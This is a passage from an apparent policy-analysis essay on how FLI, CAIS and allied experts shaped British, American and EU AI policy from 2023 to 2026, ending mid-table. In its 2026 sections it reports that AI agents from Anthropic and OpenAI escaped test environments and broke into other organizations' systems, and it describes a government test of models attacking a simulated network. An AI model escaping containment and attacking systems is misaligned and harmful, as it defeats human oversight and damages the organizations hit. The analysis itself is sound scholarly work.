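On 24 May, Sunak acknowledged "existential threats" in a joint statement with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) names the three executives, Sunak and the technology secretary, but nobody from a nonprofit. The executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. CAIS must have been collecting signatures by then, so its statement might have come up, but nothing in the official text suggests it did.

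Over the summer the Taskforce turned toward safety. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times in April that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke first of growth and public services, then said "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely. Hogarth cited the extinction statement when he called on specialists to join. By September he had recruited David Krueger, who had suggested the statement's single sentence. Bengio had become an adviser and CAIS a partner organization. Byline Times (2023) also lists Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as part of the Taskforce. His research center was working with the government on the summit.

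This is probably the best evidence that CAIS influenced any government in 2023, and it fits Haas's account well. Several of the people involved had published their causal beliefs before taking posts in government. The April Taskforce could easily have become a fund for chatbots in hospitals and schools, but that alternative disappeared. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament lists research on evaluating what models can do among the summit's objectives.

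The evidence is weakest for Haas's third step. Hogarth had formed his views before CAIS published its statement, and Sunak appointed him. The public record shows that CAIS had contact with the Taskforce, but not that CAIS's advice changed a decision.

Organizations based in Britain had more direct access. That summer the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, presented a paper on regulating the most advanced models to the prime minister's AI advisers. The think tank's main funder was the fund that distributes much of Tallinn's giving, and some of the paper's co-authors worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Keck and Sikkink's account would lead one to look for a British ally with access to ministers, but the think tank was giving its own advice rather than passing on demands from FLI or CAIS.

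There is less evidence that public pressure moved Sunak, whose cautious reply to the extinction statement made no commitments. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the Taskforce, told an audience of effective altruists in June that dwelling on apocalyptic risks was not usually an effective way to deal with policymakers. He urged them to take jobs in government instead, because officials and safety researchers knew too little about each other's work. Haydn Belfield, who researched existential risk at Cambridge, doubted that groups like his had become better at lobbying. He thought the world had changed more than the groups, which had petitioned the government for years.

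At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned problems of control, but not extinction, and accepted no binding duties. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute there as the Taskforce's permanent successor. FLI's recommendations before the summit encouraged a course he had already chosen.

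In 2025 Sunak sought advice on a paid post at Anthropic from ACOBA, the committee that vetted the jobs of former ministers (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025). This is consistent with a long-standing interest in AI, but a job two years later is very weak evidence about why he acted in 2023.

### The United States: other experts, other fears

The clearest American case of expert influence came before ChatGPT. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who later became Biden's special adviser on AI, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He arrived at the White House in 2021 as one of a small group who believed that computing power largely determined AI's capabilities and that AI would matter greatly for national security. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025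 interview, he recalls that the group spent 2021 and 2022 putting in place controls on advanced chip exports to China.

Nearly all of Haas's procedure applies to this group. Its members are known, at least one of them published the causal belief before taking office, and the policy followed from that belief. By Buchanan's account, national security adviser Jake Sullivan listened to them when few people cared about AI. A credible alternative was to let American companies keep selling the chips.

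The group had financial links to AI risk organizations. Jason Matheny brought Buchanan into government from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research center that Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the center received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that staff on such arrangements were shaping policy for their funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

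But the group's aims differed from those of FLI and CAIS. Buchanan said that the official case for the controls rested on uses such as nuclear weapons modeling and did not assume that anyone would build human-level AI. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) reports that he wants the United States to have some security uses of AI "before China does, full stop". Open Philanthropy therefore helped fund experts whose main success was in a contest between states. The controls might also slow dangerous AI development in China, but they did not require American companies to slow down.

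In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to him on a laptop in the Oval Office. According to the profile *Arati Prabhakar*, Biden immediately asked how people would use it and what other countries were doing. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, attributes the policies that followed to the shock of ChatGPT.

The best testimony about an outside group concerns the Center for Humane Technology, not FLI or CAIS. That spring Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of Biden's AI strategy, met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the nonprofit, which Reed had helped set up in 2018. They told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that new tools would soon be able to exploit software flaws and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting hardened his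 belief that AI would shake American life, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*.

Tristan Harris had signed the pause letter, so FLI could claim him as an ally. But Reed said the main danger was losing the ability to tell what is real. He also worried about homemade bioweapons, but added that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". He was already inclined to agree with his visitors, having spent years criticizing social media companies and helped to draft California's privacy law.

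Official documents from that spring have the same emphasis. Prabhakar invited the chief executives to the May meeting to discuss "current and near-term" risks, according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). Afterwards the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and said the meeting continued its earlier policies. Vice President Kamala Harris, in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), also spoke of safety, civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy. The officials almost certainly knew of the pause letter by then, but they did not repeat its concern about losing control of civilization.

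Twelve days after that meeting, Altman asked Congress to regulate AI, warning that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" (Keegan, 2023, *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*). Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, testified beside him. FLI's letter had made it easier for senators to ask about a pause, but a chief executive's request for rules helps senators who already want to write them.

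The July commitments came mainly from bargaining with companies. At the May meeting, officials told the executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text that included a promise to let outsiders test models before release. Critics called the result toothless, and officials replied that it was what they could achieve in a month. Other advocates had access too. The week before the announcement, Kamala Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

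Executive Order 14110 had many contributors, which makes it hard to credit any one group. Biden's cabinet and his science advisory council had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned executives and advocates at several others. "He was as impressed and alarmed as anyone," Reed said, according to Fortune (2023). Barack Obama helped draft the policy, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). The result was a 111-page list of priorities. Politico interpreted its length as an attempt to paper over tension between rival factions in Washington (quoted in Political Wire, *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order*, 2023).

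The order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of their safety tests. This part of the order was close to what AI risk organizations wanted. The 2022 Blueprint had no such requirement, so the order could plausibly have covered only discrimination, privacy and fraud. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attributes much of the order to RAND, which had Open Philanthropy funding and was by then headed by Matheny. If that is right, experts who shared a funder with CAIS probably helped get the reporting rule adopted. That is some evidence for Haas's account, but much weaker evidence that CAIS itself had influence.

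Officials have since disagreed about what mattered. Buchanan told an interviewer in Washington AI Network (2024) that the administration "was into AI even before ChatGPT", and ChinaTalk's summary of his later interview credits technical understanding rather than passion or lobbying. As a former expert adviser, he has an obvious reason to favor that explanation. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for changing the American debate. According to Fortune (2025), he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely the press can criticize AI, and the poll cannot show why Biden's officials wrote a particular rule.

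### The European Union: FLI's quieter work

FLI's strongest claim to have influenced a law rests on work it did before the pause letter. It opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and had three people there by late 2022. The Commission designed its proposal around the purpose of each AI system. A system that finds skin cancer in photographs has one purpose, but a large language model has too many to list.

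The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained why this gap mattered in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022). Hundreds of applications might depend on one general-purpose system, so a single flaw could affect them all. If the law put duties only on the companies that built those applications, small European firms would have to guarantee the safety of an American or Chinese system they could not inspect. FLI wanted the original developers to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, register their systems and submit to an independent assessment before selling them.

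It supported this with examples of extremist content, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data, and did not mention extinction. European lawmakers already had product safety rules and were keen to protect small companies, so FLI's proposals suited them. In Haas's terms, FLI explained how the problem worked and helped to formulate a policy. It also acted like a conventional lobbyist by choosing the arguments most likely to appeal to its audience.

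An aide's account supports the claim of influence. Kai Zenner, who worked on the AI Act for the German member Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, though they sometimes worried too much about the technology. NEWS.am, summarizing a 2022 Politico report, wrote that FLI had influenced some of the law's most controversial elements and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. But Slovenia raised the issue before FLI did, proposing an article on general-purpose AI in 2021 while it chaired the negotiations among member states. FLI noted that Voss had suggested a version of its definition, and it borrowed part of its argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organization.

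Less than four weeks after the date of FLI's pause letter, 12 Members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) that they agreed with the letter's "core message" that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules specifically for foundation models, but they rejected some of FLI's "more alarmist statements" and did not support a pause. According to China Daily (2023), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation", which the letter achieved with these members.

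It is less certain how much FLI's letter changed. The members said that public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement had made them reconsider their work, which sounds like the effect of ChatGPT. They had also been negotiating rules on general-purpose AI for more than a year. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* attributes the debate about special rules to the systems' sudden popularity. The letter most likely gave the members an occasion to announce something they were already moving toward.

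They also asked von der Leyen and Biden to call a global summit on AI. Britain held one instead, nearly seven months later. FLI had not asked for a summit in the pause letter, so this request weakens any claim that a single organization came up with the idea.

In September, von der Leyen (2023) read the extinction statement to the European Parliament, then turned to measures that had little to do with extinction. She asked members to finish the AI Act, which her Commission had proposed more than two years earlier. She praised companies' voluntary commitments and offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models. Her most relevant proposal was a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The functional actor account fits this speech better than the other two because she cited eminent people to support a course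 she had mostly already chosen.

By November, the AI Act's rules for the most capable models were in danger. Companies were lobbying to leave advanced systems unregulated, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, and France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded with a public campaign, announced in its *Save the EU AI Act*. In December, negotiators kept binding duties for these models. An exemption had been a real possibility, and somebody prevented it. FLI probably helped, but Parliament's negotiators had promised rules for these models in April, and many other organizations were defending them too.

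### Emergency measures or ordinary policy?

Securitization in the 1998 sense would require emergency measures that broke the normal rules, and it is hard to find any. The European Union used its ordinary legislative procedure. Britain's Taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and was modeled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. Sunak said it would "do things differently". But its money came from the government's budget, and ministers remained answerable to Parliament for it. Its speed and its recruitment of outsiders were unusual for a civil service but did not break the normal rules.

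Biden's order came closest, because it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on their models. Presidents had often used the act in peacetime, however, including to relieve a baby formula shortage in 2022. The order also did not require anyone to stop training a model.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers were still asking for recognition of the threat, backing a campaign for the government to formally treat superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They would have had little reason to do so if Sunak had already securitized AI. By Floyd's definitions, AI risk organizations had made requests and some leaders had repeated their language, but successful securitization did not follow.

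### ChatGPT, executives, China and ambition

ChatGPT is the best explanation for why governments acted in 2023. China is a useful comparison because FLI and CAIS had few contacts with officials there, yet its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April, the week before the European members' letter, as Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI systems* noted. The regulator wanted companies to submit to a security assessment before offering such services to the public, and it required the content to reflect socialist values. It issued the final rules in July, before any of the three Western governments had passed binding rules on the subject.

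A government could therefore respond to ChatGPT quickly and strictly without AI risk organizations. The content of the rules differed, though. Chinese officials worried mainly about information and political stability, consistent with the priority on ideological conformity that Kalish found there. The presence of Western groups is more likely to explain why Britain turned its attention to dangerous capabilities and loss of control than why it acted in 2023. The comparison is rough, because China already had extensive censorship and its regulator had issued deepfake rules before ChatGPT existed. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so its representatives were willing to discuss catastrophic risk when another government put it on the agenda.

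Direct access by company executives is the most serious rival explanation for Sunak's change of language. He first mentioned existential threats in an official statement after meeting three executives. But Altman and Amodei had also been at the White House on 4 May, and American officials published a list of risks that did not include existential threats, so access to the same people evidently did not lead both governments to use the same language.

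The difference may come from how the two governments wrote their texts. Sunak issued a joint statement with the executives, who could have suggested the phrase, whereas the White House wrote its own summary. The guests also differed, with Demis Hassabis attending only in London and the heads of Microsoft and Google's parent company only in Washington. Or Sunak may have been more receptive than Biden's staff, who were thinking about the failures of social media policy. The executives had much more influence over the July commitments, because the White House needed their consent.

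Competition with China explains the American chip controls, but much less of what else governments did in 2023. Sunak invited China to Bletchley, and members of the European Parliament asked even "non-democratic" countries to show restraint. Within the White House, competition could be a reason for either caution or speed. Security officials worried about Chinese and Russian military uses of AI and about its spread to terrorists, while economic officials feared that regulation would stifle American companies.

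Leaders' own ambitions explain much of who acted and how. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI before he spoke of existential threats, and hosting a summit was a relatively easy way for a middle-sized country to do so. European lawmakers hoped the AI Act would serve as a blueprint for the world. The failure of a privacy bill in 2022 had persuaded officials in Washington that Congress was too slow, which gave Biden a reason to use his own powers. Ambition alone does not explain why Sunak chose the safety of the most advanced models as the summit's subject, rather than AI's effects on jobs or health care. He plausibly did so on the advice of people who feared catastrophe, although the executives who met him in May could have given the same advice.

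| Outcome | Best-supported mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls, October 2022 | Expert advice from officials concerned with computing power and China, not from FLI or CAIS | Strong |
| General-purpose AI in drafts of the EU AI Act, 2021–2022 | Expert advice and lobbying by FLI, alongside member states and other groups | Moderate to strong |
| European members' promise of foundation model rules, April 2023 | ChatGPT and existing negotiations, with FLI's letter as the occasion | Moderate |
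| Creation of Britain's Taskforce, March 2023 | The government's economic ambitions | Strong |
| The Taskforce's turn to safety and the AI Safety Institute | Expert advice through Hogarth and the specialists he recruited, with some support from CAIS | Moderate |
| Bletchley summit and Declaration | Sunak's ambition for Britain, with expert advice on the choice of subject | Moderate for ambition, weak for FLI or CAIS |
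| American voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Bargaining between the White House and company executives | Strong |
| Reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 | Expert advice, probably including RAND's | Weak to moderate |
| Von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement, September 2023 | Outside support for a course she had already chosen | Strong that she used it, weak that it changed policy |
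| Binding duties for the most capable models in the AI Act, December 2023 | Parliament's earlier commitment, with advocacy pressure from FLI and others | Moderate for Parliament, weak for FLI |

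## How much of the influence lasted from 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and by the end of January 2025 both governing parties had lost power. The new leaders had not negotiated the Bletchley Declaration or written Biden's executive order, so they could decide afresh whether to keep any of these policies. Their decisions are a good test of whether FLI, CAIS and their allies had lasting influence or only briefly held two leaders' attention.

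Events in 2026 make the test harder to interpret. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Anything that governments set up before April 2026 and still used in December is evidence that earlier influence lasted. Anything newer may be a reaction to Mythos and the break-ins.

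### Two institutes under new governments

Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. He also said that its work would not change. The new focus gave scholars of AI ethics much more reason to be disappointed than it gave people who feared catastrophe. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

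The UK AI Security Institute was still testing the newest models in December 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

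The institute continued after Sunak, the prime minister who created it, left office, and its staff kept their view of the problem. This is most of what Haas would expect. There is less evidence that ministers act on the institute's findings, and Sunak gave it no legal power to make companies cooperate.

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its reporting requirements for companies, but his administration kept the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks if companies agreed, but Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology by other countries. That September it published an unfavorable evaluation of models from DeepSeek,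 a Chinese company.

For a while this looked like the change of referent object that the functional actor account describes as a risk. By December 2026, however, some members of Congress wanted to build on CAISI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let CAISI require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. This supports Haas's argument that an agency is useful to its founders' cause mainly because officials can turn to it in the next crisis. The sponsors may also have picked CAISI simply because it already had the relevant staff.

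The American case gives Keck and Sikkink's account the least support. Campaigners did Trump no visible political damage over the repeal. He restored nothing for more than sixteen months, and acted only after Mythos.

### Summits and a scientific panel

Governments kept meeting, as FLI had wanted, but safety stopped being the main subject, so the number of summits is a poor measure of FLI's influence. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. India called its meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

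Safety became the subject again in November 2026, at a special summit that Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. But the summit formally called for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to a Finnish minister, the summit had heeded a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister to control the most advanced models. No leading AI company is based in Barbados, Finland or Norway.

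The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. Von der Leyen had proposed a similar body in the speech in which she read out the extinction statement, but the panel came more directly from a UN advisory group's recommendation in 2024. Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, was one of the advisory group's 39 members, alongside company executives and critics of the industry. FLI therefore had a sympathetic member in the group but was far from controlling it.

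The panel is evidence for Haas's expectation that an idea lasts longer if more than one country uses it. When the American government lost interest in 2025, work continued in London, Brussels and New York. The panel also fits the third stage of Keck and Sikkink's scheme, a change of procedure, because it gives governments a regular way to consult scientists. Neither account predicts that governments will follow the panel's advice if a powerful state keeps objecting.

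### What governments said they were protecting

Biden's executive order was easy to undo because a later president could revoke it alone. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed a new order that made American dominance in AI the goal. His administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

The administration's language changed again after the Mythos model. Trump backed away from a first order on AI safety, which Mythos had partly inspired. On 2 June 2026 he signed another, which asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other departments to help set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. These measures were meant to protect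 the country's critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, a much narrower purpose than protecting humanity.

Trump's statements about AI were mixed in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). Two weeks later he made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). At the same time, technology executives signed an accord that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

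On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early November Trump told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Yet by early December the task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

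The functional actor account explains this sequence better than the other two because the June order, the choice of an intelligence chief and the condition about China all suggest that Trump meant to protect the nation. FLI and CAIS would probably welcome outside auditors whatever Trump's reasons. But they had asked for humanity to be protected from American systems as well as foreign ones, and Trump dismissed the fear behind that request.

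The renaming also shows why shared vocabulary is poor evidence of influence. In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Less than a year later the president adopted almost the same word to boast. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke for humanity much more consistently, but he has little power. In Bridgetown he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed shared baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The first dangers he raised there were AI on the battlefield and AI-driven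 falsehoods. He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a cause that FLI had taken up years before ChatGPT.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to press for the global AI safety framework. The audience for it has grown. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). But those concerns may have been about jobs or unequal access rather than extinction.

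### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Two American states and the European Union kept more of the 2023 agenda than the White House did. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and causing mass casualties or enormous damage, so the law now contains a causal belief of the AI safety community. The political arm of CAIS did not officially sponsor the bill, although its two partners on SB 1047 did.

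New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union has gone furthest. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers can meet them by following a code of practice. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission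 planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

This is the best evidence for Haas's prediction. An expert with well-known beliefs about loss of control helped write them into rules that still applied long after newspapers had lost interest in the extinction statement. The laws also fit Keck and Sikkink's fourth stage, a change of policy, and the planned investigations would be a step toward the fifth. The functional actor account explains less about these laws, because legislators passed them by ordinary procedures and put them alongside many other rules on technology.

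Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had rival bills for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a set of safety rules. Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders to schedule a vote (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

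By December there were three more ambitious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The laws in California and New York have therefore shaped what members of Congress propose. I doubt they will shape a federal law, since only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

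### From expert signatures to coalitions and named targets

FLI's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, also signed this one, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Neither of the 2023 texts had made public support a condition.

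The cross-party declaration of 2026 went further in this direction. Besides Bannon and Sanders, its endorsers included Ralph Nader, labor unions and a conservative think tank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The newspaper notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. That would be a serious weakness in an epistemic community but is normal in an advocacy network.

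FLI has also started paying for popular media. It has funded 30 projects through a program for online creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month on the program. That is $1.2 million a year, or about 7 percent of what FLI spent in 2024, so this change of strategy still accounts for a fairly small part of its budget.

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute first published in December 2024, is the best example of accountability politics since the pause letter. Independent experts grade the leading companies on their safety practices, which is a different role from signing a warning. In the summer 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep human-level AI safe. The institute published another edition in summer 2026. A bad grade embarrasses a company but does little else unless customers, investors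 or regulators act on it.

People in the movement disagree about whether a broad coalition is wise. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Anton Leicht argues that expert credibility is one of the movement's strongest assets and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin it. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will write laws for whichever organized groups turn up. Popular campaigning proved awkward for CAIS, which hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later because of clips in which he had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories.

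Elections brought in far more money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. FLI and CAIS could not back candidates because American law forbids charities from doing so. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the supporters of regulation now have some material leverage, but their opponents appear to have more.

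In November 2026 CAIS publicly criticized Anthropic, which was paying for much of that leverage. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS also charges that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. In 2023 CAIS had listed Anthropic's chief executive among the scientists whose signatures made its warning credible.

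In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), CAIS says it "joined" a coalition. But in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), CAIS says it led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The statement's contact addresses also belong to CAIS. CAIS probably wanted the coalition to look like more than a single nonprofit's project.

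The signatories were unusually varied. FLI's Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed, as did Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the British institute. But the list also includes Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI built as fast as possible, Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long attacked the AI safety movement's ideas. The wording helped bring them together because it reports that Anthropic "warns" of AI escaping human control, which people could sign without believing the warning themselves.

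These campaigns show a clear move from appeals by experts toward coalitions and named targets, as one would expect from Keck and Sikkink's account. Extinction was a difficult campaign issue because it involved a long causal chain. Naming a company helps with this too, because people can judge whether the company kept its promises without a theory of superintelligence. Experts still sign, but many of the most eminent signatories of the 2026 statement are law professors, mathematicians and physicists with no special knowledge of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

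The evidence supports Keck and Sikkink's prediction about durability much less than their description of tactics. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after CAIS published the statement, which contains no request to any government. Anthropic's defenders can also point out that Hendrycks became an adviser to its rival xAI in 2023, and that a co-founder of xAI signed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies who helped create it. That may matter to its staff, but it has not yet changed what any government requires.

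### Incidents and insiders

Much of the attention to AI risk in 2026 came from people inside AI companies. In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Later that month, King Charles urged the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia to keep AI under control (*King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

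Hubinger had been saying much the same thing for years, and few people outside the field had noticed. Since neither he nor his message had changed much, the later attention must have been mostly due to events. By September, Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations, and OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

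In the CAIS newsletter article *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute the surge to Coxon's post and to AI executives' calls for a slowdown. CAIS had good reason to claim credit for itself, so the fact that it credited others is fairly strong evidence that it did not cause the surge.

The companies' part in this revives the suspicions of 2023. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, within the same two weeks that they released new flagship models and filed to go public. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. That may explain some of the talk, but the break-ins happened to real organizations, and politicians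 could worry about them without accepting any forecast of extinction.

FLI and CAIS may still have influenced how people understood the incidents. A politician in 2022 would probably have treated an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary security failure. In 2026 Hawley wrote of models "going rogue", and Sanders wrote of companies losing control of their technology. Haas expects experts' earlier interpretations to become useful after a shock, and both organizations had spent years spreading this interpretation. By 2026, however, the companies were using the same language, so the senators' words alone don't show whom they learned it from.

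### Participants or bystanders in 2026?

Several requests from the pause letter reappeared in official measures or proposals.

| Request in March 2023 | Closest measure by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
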